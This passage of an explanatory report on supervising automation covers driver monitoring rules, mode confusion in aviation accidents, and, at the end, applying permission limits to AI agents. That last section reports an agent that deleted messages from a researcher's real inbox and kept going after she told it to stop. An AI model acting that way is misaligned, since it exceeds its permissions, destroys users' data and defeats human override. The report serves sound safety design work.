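| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second pause on emergency action begins |
| About 1 | Operator looks up |
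| 0.2 | Pause ends; alert sounds and the car starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The car detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. At 44 mph, with the 7 m/s² of braking available to Uber's software, the time-budget formula gives 4.2 seconds after the first detection to start braking. But each time the software reclassified her, it ignored her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

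Uber added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the cars brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to act, but no alert sounded until the second was over. After the pause, the software was designed to brake fully only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually. Ignoring the time brakes take to build up pressure, full braking from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed to under 30 km/h.

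Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

This left the operator as the only safeguard, and she had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. A television programme was streaming on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause but traced that failure partly to Uber, listing ineffective oversight of operators and the lack of adequate measures against complacency among the contributing causes. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It banned phone use and had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

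The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. After the crash, the company put a second person back in each car, monitored operators in real time and dropped the one-second pause.

### Countermeasures

| Countermeasure | What triggers it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel torque sensor | No turning force on the wheel | Eyes off the road |
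| Camera | Eyes or head turned away, or eyes closed | A driver looking ahead and thinking about something else |
| Escalating warnings | Continued inattention | Drivers who learn to do just enough to silence them |
| Lockout | Repeated inattention | The first lapse |
| Training | None; it comes before the drive | Lapses the driver does not notice |

Torque sensors are cheap because the steering system already contains one, but they are easy to fool. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, notes that in some cars a weight attached to the wheel will do it. Under the older European rules he describes, a car could travel for a minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h, with nobody holding the wheel before the system switched off. Torque sensors also give false alarms, since a driver can rest both hands on the wheel without turning it.

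Drivers adapt to warnings. In an IIHS study published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They received 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. Over the month they let fewer warnings escalate. That may mean they were paying more attention, or only that they had learned when to nudge the wheel.

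A lockout gives drivers a reason not to treat warnings as routine. It works best if it comes early, but a strict lockout also penalizes drivers when the camera makes a mistake, and they may respond by not using the system.

Training has worked best in aviation, where airlines teach pilots how automation fails and how their own attention drifts. Two trained pilots also check each other. Car buyers have nothing comparable. UN Regulation 171, the approval rule for Level 2 systems, requires manufacturers to provide free, plain explanations, but UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) states that neither the rule nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand them.

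Another approach is to return the task to the person now and then. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1996 that people who took over the engine gauges for ten minutes were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards. A car could hand back control on a quiet stretch of road, although every handover carries some risk.

### Availability under Regulation 157

The driver watching a film on the motorway has no duty to supervise, so UN Regulation 157 requires only that the driver be able to respond to a takeover request. The car must issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt.

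The car must also check that the driver is available. Paragraph 6.1 of the United Nations text gives examples of suitable evidence, such as blinking, a deliberate head or body movement, or use of a control that only the driver can reach. At least two such criteria must each have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds. If they have not, or if the car can no longer monitor two, it must warn the driver at once. If the driver does not respond suitably, the car must issue a takeover request no more than 15 seconds after the warning begins.

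If a driver falls asleep just after satisfying both criteria, the car may take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 and then wait the minimum 10 before starting to stop. That is 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h. The car drives itself throughout, so this is acceptable as long as it encounters nothing it cannot handle. Manufacturers may use shorter intervals and have to justify the ones they choose.

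A driver engrossed in a film blinks and moves normally and so counts as available. The availability criteria detect sleep and illness well, but they do not measure how long the driver will need to understand what is happening on the road.

### Hands-off and eyes-off limits in Regulation 171

A Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road constantly, so Regulation 171 is stricter about where the driver looks. The timings below come from the 01 series of amendments, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published in September 2025. They apply above 10 km/h, and each is the latest time allowed.

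| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Strengthen the request with sound, vibration or both | 289 m |
| 13 s | Demand that the driver steer without assistance | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begin to stop by itself | 650 m |

Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. If the driver looks back after a request and then away again for at least one of the next two seconds, the car must repeat the request immediately. It must also respond to repeated short glances, but the manufacturer chooses how.

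The car must ask the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds of hands-off driving, or after ten if the camera confirms that the driver is watching the road. Sound or vibration follows within another ten seconds. The 01 series lets the car omit these requests on motorways at up to 130 km/h, but it must still ask the driver to take the wheel at least five seconds before any operating limit it can foresee. If it detects the limit later than that, it must generally demand that the driver steer at once, and the manufacturer has to show the approval authority that drivers can control such situations.

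The original text also required the system to become unavailable until the next engine start if the driver's inattention had made the car begin stopping itself more than once. A driver could therefore ignore one complete sequence of warnings and still switch the system back on.

Mütze, of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argued that the first warning for looking away should come after two seconds. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Longer glances may be less dangerous when the car is steering and keeping its distance, but Mütze also cites a finding that experienced users were almost twice as likely to be distracted with assistance on. EU rules on general distraction warnings already set the limit at 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, with a possible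 extension to five. It is odd to allow five seconds as standard in cars whose assistance encourages drivers to look away.

The World Forum has since gone further, adopting a 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), strengthens driver monitoring and lets the car start manoeuvres by itself on ordinary roads, and on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group did not answer the question, replying that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new capabilities brought assistance too close to automated driving.

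### Tesla's recall and the BlueCruise crashes

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the automatic steering, and suspended that feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

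NHTSA published the findings behind the recall in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, which would normally have given an attentive driver time to brake. In 19 of those, it was visible for at least ten seconds.

At the same time, the agency opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had already been in 20 crashes that concerned the agency, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. Without a crash rate, 20 crashes among two million cars cannot show whether the update reduced the risk, but they show that it did not remove the problem.

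Ford's BlueCruise is a fairer test of camera monitoring, since it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera tracks their eyes. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using it struck a stationary car at night on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the other driver. Eight days later, another hit stationary vehicles on a motorway in Philadelphia, also at night, and killed two people. The NTSB investigated both crashes and found that each Ford was travelling at about 70 mph (113 km/h) or more. Police charged the Philadelphia driver with driving under the influence. A camera that checks whether a driver's eyes are on the road may well miss that kind of impairment.

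In its own inquiry, NHTSA also found that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects detected far ahead when the car was traveling above 62 mph, to avoid braking for false detections. The driver therefore had to be the safeguard. If darkness hid the stopped car until it was 100 m away, a driver at 70 mph who braked at 8 m/s² would have had 1.2 seconds to start braking in time to stop. Many attentive drivers would have reacted too late, and a camera monitoring them could not have prevented that.

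### Crash rates with partial automation

Tesla reports that its cars travel much further between crashes with Autopilot on than the average American car does. Such comparisons mislead because drivers use these systems mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose cars crash once per million kilometres on motorways and three times on other roads. If 95% of assisted driving is on motorways and 30% of manual driving is, a system with no effect would appear to cut the crash rate by 54%. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, showed in 2023 that adjusting Tesla's figures for road type and drivers' ages removed most or all of the apparent advantage.

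IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance claims and police reports for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. In 2024 they reported finding no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that features such as automatic emergency braking already prevent. These were older systems, mostly without cameras watching the driver, so the result is weak evidence about the best current designs, but anyone who claims a benefit still needs to demonstrate it.

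In 2024, IIHS also rated the safeguards, including driver monitoring, warnings and lockouts, on 14 partial-automation systems. It rated one "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor", including BlueCruise.

### Can monitoring make long supervision reliable?

The NTSB and IIHS treat weak monitoring as something manufacturers can fix. On this view, most crashes so far reflect torque sensors, lax warnings and missing lockouts, and a car that detects within a few seconds that its driver has looked away should prevent many of them. The 59 crashes in which a hazard was in view for five seconds are good evidence for this.

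ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) rejects the driver's role as supervisor. It argues that people are bad at supervising, and that asking them to watch a machine for long periods and then act in a split second is "a recipe for disaster". A driver whose eyes are on the road may not be paying attention. UNECE acknowledges this in its own rules, which describe driver monitoring as "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

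The strongest evidence for ETSC's side comes from Volvo. Trent Victor and colleagues reported in 2018 on 76 people who supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large rubbish bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the object, and a camera would have classed all 21 as attentive. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. Many of these drivers had apparently expected the car to avoid the object. The test track may have encouraged that belief, since people assume that experimenters will not let them get hurt.

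Supervision can be worth having even when it is poor. If a system needs correcting once every 10,000 km and the driver catches 95% of its errors, one error gets through every 200,000 km. If engineers improve the system tenfold and the driver, now more trusting, catches only 70%, one gets through every 333,000 km, which is safer. The improvement makes things worse only if the driver catches fewer than half of the errors. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for cars on sale, so ETSC's conclusion does not follow from poor vigilance alone.

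Driver monitoring seems most useful against long lapses, such as texting or sleep, and least useful when a driver who looks attentive has only a second or two to realise that the car will not brake. In those cases the car needs to brake by itself, however the regulation classifies the driver. Merat and Louw also ask whether a car that is working properly should hand control to an impaired driver who asks for it, and suggest that people should have less authority to take over after long periods of automation. That would protect a drowsy driver from a bad decision, but it would also weaken the override when nobody is sure whether the driver or the car is right.

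Better crash data would narrow the disagreement. ETSC points out that American manufacturers have to report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA, which can investigate and order recalls, whereas the EU has no central agency to do the same.

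## Preventing confusion about who is in control

A camera can confirm that a driver is watching the road, but not that the driver knows what the car is doing. Even an alert, skilled driver may leave the lane if they believe the car is steering when it stopped doing so a few seconds ago.

### Mode error, mode confusion and automation surprise

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the system is in. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one, such as typing a password with caps lock on. An automation surprise happens when the system does something the person did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect.

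Mode confusion, mode error and automation surprise often occur in sequence. For example, the lane markings fade, the car stops steering and the driver does not notice (mode confusion). The driver lets go of the wheel to open a bottle (mode error), and the car drifts towards the next lane (automation surprise). Each can also occur alone. A driver who knows that lane keeping is off may still let go of the wheel out of habit. Another may know that adaptive cruise control is on and still be surprised when the car speeds up on a slip road because the lorry ahead is gone.

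*How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) divides surprises in cars into the absence of an expected action and the presence of an unexpected one. It treats the absence of an expected action as harmless, as when a car fails to move off after the car in front does. That is true of its examples but not in general, because a car that stops steering without warning has also failed to perform an expected action.

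### Four causes

Much of the evidence on what causes this confusion comes from the flight management system, a computer that can fly a route airline pilots enter into it. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. The replies and the accidents the paper discusses point to four causes.

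The pilots gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Most often, a pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent that the aircraft could not maintain at a safe airspeed, so the system switched to a mode that protected the airspeed and let the rate change. This switch is useful envelope protection, so a designer can't simply remove it.

**One control can have several effects.** On the Airbus A320, selecting a lower altitude normally only changed the target altitude. If the aircraft was within about 200 feet of the previous target, the same action also started "open descent", a mode that put the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

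All the information about what the system was doing was available in the cockpit, but the pilots had to piece it together from several screens and panels. Some targets were on pages that nobody had open at the time.

**Side effects between functions**

When a pilot reduced the cruising speed on one page, the descent speed on another page did not change, so the aircraft accelerated at the start of the descent.

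Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected. The airline had three versions of the software in use at once, and a format that worked on one aircraft failed on another. Cars that receive software updates create a similar risk, because an update can make a driver's knowledge of the car wrong overnight.

Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had experienced a surprise were probably more likely to reply. The counts therefore show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often they occur.

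### Testing pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots in a 737-300 simulator for an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers designed the flight to test the problem areas from the survey.

Routine tasks went well, with fewer than six pilots having difficulty with any of them. Unusual situations went much worse:

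| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which would push the thrust levers forward again |
| Cancel the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic | 3 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |
| State when the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew the height |
| Notice that the glideslope signal, which guides the descent, has failed | Some took several minutes while looking at the display concerned |
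| Activate a mode after entering a new target | 5 of the 6 trainees and 2 of the 14 experienced pilots forgot at least once |

The glideslope result applies directly to display design because the failure made an indicator disappear, and people are slow to notice that something is no longer there.

The take-off result is less certain. The pilots described the procedure without carrying it out, and a pilot who felt the levers move might have held them back. One of the four who answered correctly did so only because he believed it was standard procedure.

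These failure rates don't apply to ordinary flights, since the researchers chose situations they expected to be difficult. The results do show that competence in daily use can hide large gaps in knowledge. Pilots got by with a few familiar modes, so they had little chance to discover what they did not know about the rest.

Later work suggests that the problem was not limited to one aircraft. In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported an eye-tracking study of 20 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots watched speed and altitude closely but often failed to check that the mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the mode changed by itself.

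Pilots' own accounts are more favourable, though not reassuring. In a survey of 276 pilots at a US airline, published in AeroSafety World (2010), 62% said they deliberately checked the navigation mode at least 86% of the time after reprogramming a route. About 12% said they checked it 60% of the time or less.

### The FAA's 2013 report

Twenty years after the simulator study, the US Federal Aviation Administration published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. A working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and researchers had examined accident reports, hundreds of voluntary incident reports and observations from more than 9,000 flights.

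The group found that pilots still made errors because they were confused about autoflight modes, despite improvements in training and design since an FAA review in 1996. They also still made mistakes programming the flight management system, sometimes relied too much on automation, and were sometimes reluctant to intervene.

The group recommended better training and procedures in the short term. In the long term, it wanted manufacturers to reduce the number and complexity of modes from the pilot's perspective and to give better feedback when a mode changes. This order reflects how long airliners stay in service, since an airline can change its training within a year but may fly the same cockpit for thirty years.

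The report also credited pilots with routinely preventing accidents by handling equipment faults and unexpected events. Counting mode errors but not these successes would make pilots look like a worse safeguard than they are.

### Eastern 401

On 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed TriStar was approaching Miami when the light that should have shown the nose wheel was down did not come on, because its bulbs had burned out. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot to hold that altitude over the dark Everglades, and turned their attention to the light.

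A light push on the control column, probably accidental, released the altitude hold. The autopilot stayed on, but now it held only the pitch attitude set by the latest pressure on the column. The aircraft began to descend too gently for anyone to feel.

The altimeters showed the descent, and a half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low. But the chime came from a speaker at the flight engineer's station, and the engineer had gone below the cockpit to look at the nose wheel. The NTSB also found that a mismatch between two computers could have left one pilot's altitude-hold light on after altitude hold had disengaged. The first officer noticed that something was wrong with the altitude only seconds before impact. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board.

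The NTSB blamed the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes. That is fair, because one of them should have been flying the aircraft, but the design made the lapse much more dangerous. One unintended push turned off a function the crew was relying on, and the only sound that might have alerted them was brief and in the wrong place.

### Air Inter 148

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was descending towards Strasbourg at night when it hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It had been losing height at about 3,300 feet per minute, several times the normal rate.

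The pilots could command a descent as an angle or as a vertical speed. They used the same knob and the same small window for both, and a separate button selected between them. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "–3.3", and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "–33". The leading explanation is that the crew wanted 3.3 degrees, dialled in 33 and did not notice that the system was in vertical-speed mode.

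The two commands are very different:

vertical speed = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet per minute, while one descending at 3,300 feet per minute is on a slope of about 12 degrees.

Investigators could not prove what had happened and also considered a fault in the selector. The aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system, which might have alerted the crew whatever the cause. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits, such as "–3300", so that it no longer looked like an angle.

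Three years later, *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested whether pilots would catch such a mix-up. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated approaches by commanding a descent angle. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical-speed mode instead. Ten of the 12 did not detect the high rate of descent until the aircraft was well below its intended path.

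The study shows that an alert pilot with a head-up display can miss the consequences of the error, but not how often pilots would make the error themselves, because the experimenter made it. These pilots had no reason to doubt that they had selected the right mode, and that expectation may have made them less likely to believe the instruments.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high on a clear-weather approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying, who was new to the 777, selected the "flight level change" mode to descend. But the crew had set 3,000 feet as the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing, so the aircraft started to climb towards it.

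The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, those two actions put the autothrottle into a state labelled HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are. A pilot could easily take the label to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed.

With the engines at idle, the speed fell from the target of 137 knots to about 103. A low-airspeed alert sounded 11 seconds before impact, and the crew tried too late to climb away. The tail struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

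The pilot had believed that the autothrottle would always keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The 777's autothrottle could switch itself on at low speed in many situations, but not from HOLD mode. Because this exception rarely comes up, years of experience can strengthen the mistaken belief.

The NTSB's probable cause included the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of speed control and poor monitoring of the airspeed. It found that the complexity of the automatic systems, and inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, contributed to the accident. During certification of the Boeing 787, an FAA test pilot had raised a concern about similar behaviour, and Boeing responded by adding a description of the behaviour to the 787's manual.

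The Nagoya and 737 MAX accidents were harder to recover from than the Asiana accident, because the automation was actively moving the stabilizer. Any of the three pilots in the Asiana cockpit could have prevented the accident by watching the airspeed. But the busiest point of the flight is a poor time to rely on a pilot to notice that the automation is not helping.

### A formal check for mode confusion

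An engineer can look for such traps before anyone flies the aircraft or drives the car. Around 2000, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, and separately Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel, developed methods that compare the machine with what its user believes about it. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the machine as a set of states, and list the events that move it from one state to another.
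2. Describe the person's beliefs in the same way, using manuals, training material or interviews.
3. Start both descriptions in matching states, apply each possible event to both, and record the resulting pair.
4. Repeat from every new pair until no more appear.
5. Find the pairs that disagree, and trace the events that led to them.

A program called a model checker does the search. Rushby demonstrated the method on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner, where the search automatically found the sequence of events behind a known problem. As the aircraft climbed close to its selected altitude, the autopilot entered a "capture" mode to level off. If the pilot then adjusted the rate of climb, the autopilot left that mode, and the aircraft could climb past the selected altitude without leveling off.

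Degani and Heymann look for two problems besides a false belief about the current mode. The machine may change modes in response to an action that the user does not know about, or it may ignore an action that the user expects to work. The second problem appeared in Sarter and Woods's simulator study, where six of the 20 pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach key again would cancel the approach mode. Heymann and Degani later developed a procedure that generates a user model and an interface from a description of the machine.

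### A worked example

Suppose a car has lane keeping and speed control, and a button switches both on. Braking cancels both, but steering cancels only lane keeping. If the lane markings disappear, the car turns off lane keeping without warning and continues to control the speed.

The machine therefore has three states: both on, speed only, and off. The driver believes that any input cancels everything and has never noticed the silent change, so the driver thinks the car is either on or off. The search starts with both functions on and the driver aware that they are.

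| Car / driver's belief | Event | New car state / new belief | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on / on | Driver brakes | Off / off | Yes |
| Both on / on | Driver steers | Speed only / off | No |
| Both on / on | Markings disappear | Speed only / on | No |
| Speed only / off | Driver steers | Speed only / off | No |
| Speed only / off | Driver brakes | Off / off | Yes |
| Speed only / on | Driver steers | Speed only / off | No |
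| Speed only / on | Driver brakes | Off / off | Yes |

Pressing the button always returns the pair to "both on / on". When everything is off, the other events change nothing. The car and driver can reach four of the six possible pairs, and in two of those four, the car's half of the pair does not match the driver's.

In the pair "speed only / off", speed control is on but the driver thinks everything is off. Suppose the car is following a lorry at 80 km/h with a set speed of 130 km/h. The driver steers onto an exit road and lifts off the accelerator, expecting the car to slow at perhaps 0.5 m/s². With the lorry no longer ahead, the car accelerates at 1 m/s². After four seconds it is travelling at 94 km/h instead of the 73 km/h the driver expected.

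In the pair "speed only / on", nobody is steering. If the car points half a degree away from the lane direction at 130 km/h, it moves sideways at 0.3 m/s and crosses a line 0.9 m away in about three seconds.

The designer can remove the exit-road problem by making steering cancel everything, so that the driver's belief becomes true. The missing markings are harder to deal with because the car cannot steer by lines it does not detect, so the designer has to change the driver's belief instead, with a warning the driver is very unlikely to miss. A realistic model should also include an event in which the driver misses the warning, which brings back the bad pair. The method can show that a dangerous state is possible, but not how likely it is.

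Whatever mode the car is in, and whatever mode the driver believes it is in, braking makes the two match. This is useful because a driver who is unsure of the mode can brake and be certain of it.

The result depends heavily on what the driver believes. Another driver might think that each input cancels only its own function, so braking leaves lane keeping on. This driver could brake with both hands off the wheel, not realizing that the car has stopped steering. The first driver could not get into that state by braking. UN Regulation 157 prevents it by requiring the car to keep steering when a driver brakes with their hands off the wheel.

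Drivers seem to hold a variety of beliefs about who is in control. In an online survey about who performs the driving tasks after a driver intervenes, Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, found no dominant mental model of the mode changes in specific scenarios. An engineer who checks a car against only one mental model therefore covers only some of its users. It is better to check the car against every belief that turns up in interviews, then change the design where several of them lead to trouble.

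### Design rules, and how cars measure up

The causes suggest a rule for each kind of trap:

| Cause | Design rule | Accident it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Change the person did not command | Use sound or vibration to announce any change that gives the person more to do, and continue until they respond | Eastern 401 |
| One control with several meanings | Use separate controls, or formats that nobody could mistake for each other | Air Inter 148 |
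| Weak display | Show who is doing each task, and signal a loss by making something appear | Asiana 214 |
| Side effects between functions | Keep functions independent or cancel them together, and provide one input that always gives full manual control | Asiana 214 |

Having fewer modes helps with all four, and Sarter and Woods and the FAA's working group both recommended it. Four functions that a driver can switch on and off independently make 16 combinations. A manufacturer could group them into three or four settings, but drivers who want only cruise control might then be unable to select it alone.

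Some production cars have broken the rule about announcements. Carsten and Martens found that some Level 2 cars signalled the loss of lane keeping only by changing an icon, while others added a sound only if the driver's hands were off the wheel. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes-Benz E-Class, a small steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey. A driver watching the road, as a Level 2 driver should, would probably notice the loss only when the car began to drift. These designs date from 2018 or earlier, and newer cars may do better.

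In a study that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2019, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues tested whether people could understand the E-Class display. They showed videos of it to 80 people, half of whom had received brief training. Most of the untrained people had trouble recognising when lane centring was inactive. Training helped, but even trained people often could not explain why lane centring had stopped. The participants could study the display without having to drive, so drivers in traffic would presumably do no better.

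Displaying the SAE level would not solve this. Carsten and Martens consider the levels too coarse to be useful to a driver, who needs to know whether the car is controlling its speed, whether it is keeping its lane and whether it can handle the next roundabout. They want a driver to be able to tell with one short glance whether a function is on.

Side effects and transitions also cause problems on real roads. Kim's study of a car with several levels of automation found mode confusion connected with changes between levels. This fits the worked example, in which the mode the driver believes the car is in differs from its actual mode only after a change.

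The evidence that these problems exist is stronger than the evidence that the rules solve them. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 publications and found only one long-term study in everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. The review also found no direct way to measure whether someone knows the current mode. Eye tracking can show that a driver looked at an icon, but not that the driver understood it.

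### Mode rules in UN Regulation 157

The stated purpose of the interface requirements in the United Nations text is to prevent "misunderstanding or misuse by the driver." Two paragraphs deal with confusion about modes.

Paragraph 6.2.6 bans the car from dropping automatically to a lesser driving function. This protects both the driver who thinks the car is fully manual and the driver who thinks the Level 3 system is still on. The second driver would be in greater danger, because a car that dropped to Level 2 would keep steering and braking much as before while nobody watched the road. In the formal check, the ban removes both pairs, since the car can leave automated driving only for manual driving.

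A drawback of the ban is that the driver goes from doing none of the driving to doing all of it, possibly within seconds of looking up from a film, although the steering support may fade out. The ban also cannot prevent confusion if the driver then switches on a Level 2 system, which may make silent changes of its own.

Paragraph 6.4.2 covers the status displays:

- If the car refuses to switch the system on, it must show the driver that the system is unavailable.
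- While the system is active, the car must show a dedicated symbol and an indication that the driver can easily notice in peripheral vision, such as a light on the rim of the steering wheel.
- The peripheral indication must change when a takeover request begins, for example by flashing or changing colour.
- When the system switches off, the car must give a visual signal, which may simply be the disappearance of the active symbol. It must add a sound unless the system switches off after a takeover request that already included one.

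These rules require stronger signals than the displays that Carsten and Martens criticised. Their main weakness is that they let a system signal "off" by removing a symbol, and pilots were slow to notice the missing glideslope indicator. The sound makes up for this in most cases. However, a driver who takes the wheel during an audible request may hear no separate sound confirming that the system is off, although the request ends at that moment.

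### Too many indicators

Each of these rules adds lights or sounds, and a driver can attend to only so many. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found that researchers in the literature on both cars and aviation often judged existing indicators too simple to show everything the automation could do, but that more elaborate ones risked overloading the user.

Using sound or vibration instead of visual displays to convey mode information only partly helps. According to studies in the review, sounds are less effective in a noisy cockpit, and pilots rejected them as the main way of communicating modes. Vibration worked but could become annoying because it was imprecise. More noticeable warnings can also cause problems. On Air France 447, a stall warning that stopped and restarted made the situation harder to understand.

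One proposal is to show what the system will do next instead of more information about its current mode. The motorway car could display "Lane closed in 800 m. You steer in 15 seconds", and the driver would not need to know any mode names. Sarter and Woods suggested displaying the system's past and predicted behaviour, but pointed out that the prediction would have to allow for future events.

Engineers at MIT tested part of this idea with a prototype display that showed pilots what the automation was doing with the aircraft's vertical path. Airline pilots in a simulator did significantly better with it in some scenarios based on known mode problems. It gave no measurable benefit where another display already showed the relevant information explicitly, and it did not worsen performance in any scenario.

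Such a display might well have helped on Air Inter 148, where a line sloping steeply into the ground would have been harder to overlook than a missing decimal point. But the Asiana pilots already had a prediction of their airspeed. The 777's speed display has an arrow showing what the airspeed will be in ten seconds if the trend continues. A prediction on a screen helps only if someone looks at it, so it cannot replace an alarm for the few changes that are immediately dangerous.

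Dönmez Özkan and colleagues use "prediction" more broadly, to include software that forecasts the behaviour of the system, the user and the surroundings so that it can resolve conflicts before they happen. If a car could detect that its driver was about to let go of the wheel with lane keeping off, it could warn the driver only then. They consider such forecasting more feasible in a warehouse with few people than in mixed traffic, and think it unlikely to replace mode indicators completely. They recommend using the software to prevent most conflicts and a few simple indicators to deal with the rest.

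That would reduce the number of warnings, but the predictor is itself a new automatic function. If it usually warns drivers before they make a mode error, they may start to take the absence of a warning as proof that the car is steering.

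## Applying these methods to AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through software tools. Someone might ask one to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout, and the agent then decides which files to read, what to change and which tests to run. Each use of a tool is a call. The design steps for vehicles carry over with some changes:

| Design step | Motorway car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
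| Operating envelope | Roads, speeds, weather | Permitted tools, data, destinations, spending and duration |
| Time budget | Ends when braking can no longer prevent the crash | Ends at the first irreversible action |
| Override | Brake pedal, steering wheel | Pause, cancel, revoked credentials |
| Fallback | Stop on the hard shoulder | Stop that leaves no half-finished change |

Software developers already do some of this work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that they set limits in advance, plan the task with the agent, watch its work in real time and review the result.

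### Permissions as an operating envelope

For the checkout agent, the limits might look like this. The figures are illustrative.

| Limit | Setting | What enforces it | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read and edit project files, run tests | List of available tools | Call fails |
| Data | Code and invented customer records | Account with no access to real records | Call fails |
| Destinations | The company's own code store | Network filter | Ask a person |
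| Spending | €20 per task | Billing cap | Pause |
| Duration | 60 minutes | Timer outside the agent | Stop and report |

Everything in the third column works independently of the model. Telling the model to ask before it deletes anything is much weaker, because the model may not comply. A safety researcher gave an agent such an instruction, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to (Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026).

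The ISO draft's warning about broad attributes applies here too. An agent with permission to run any Python program can do nearly anything the user's account can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a standing rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Many of those rules were roughly as broad as the Python example.

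Limits also need to cover combinations of actions. Reading customer records and contacting an outside website may each be harmless, but an agent that does both can leak the records. A designer could block outside destinations for the rest of a task once the agent has read confidential data.

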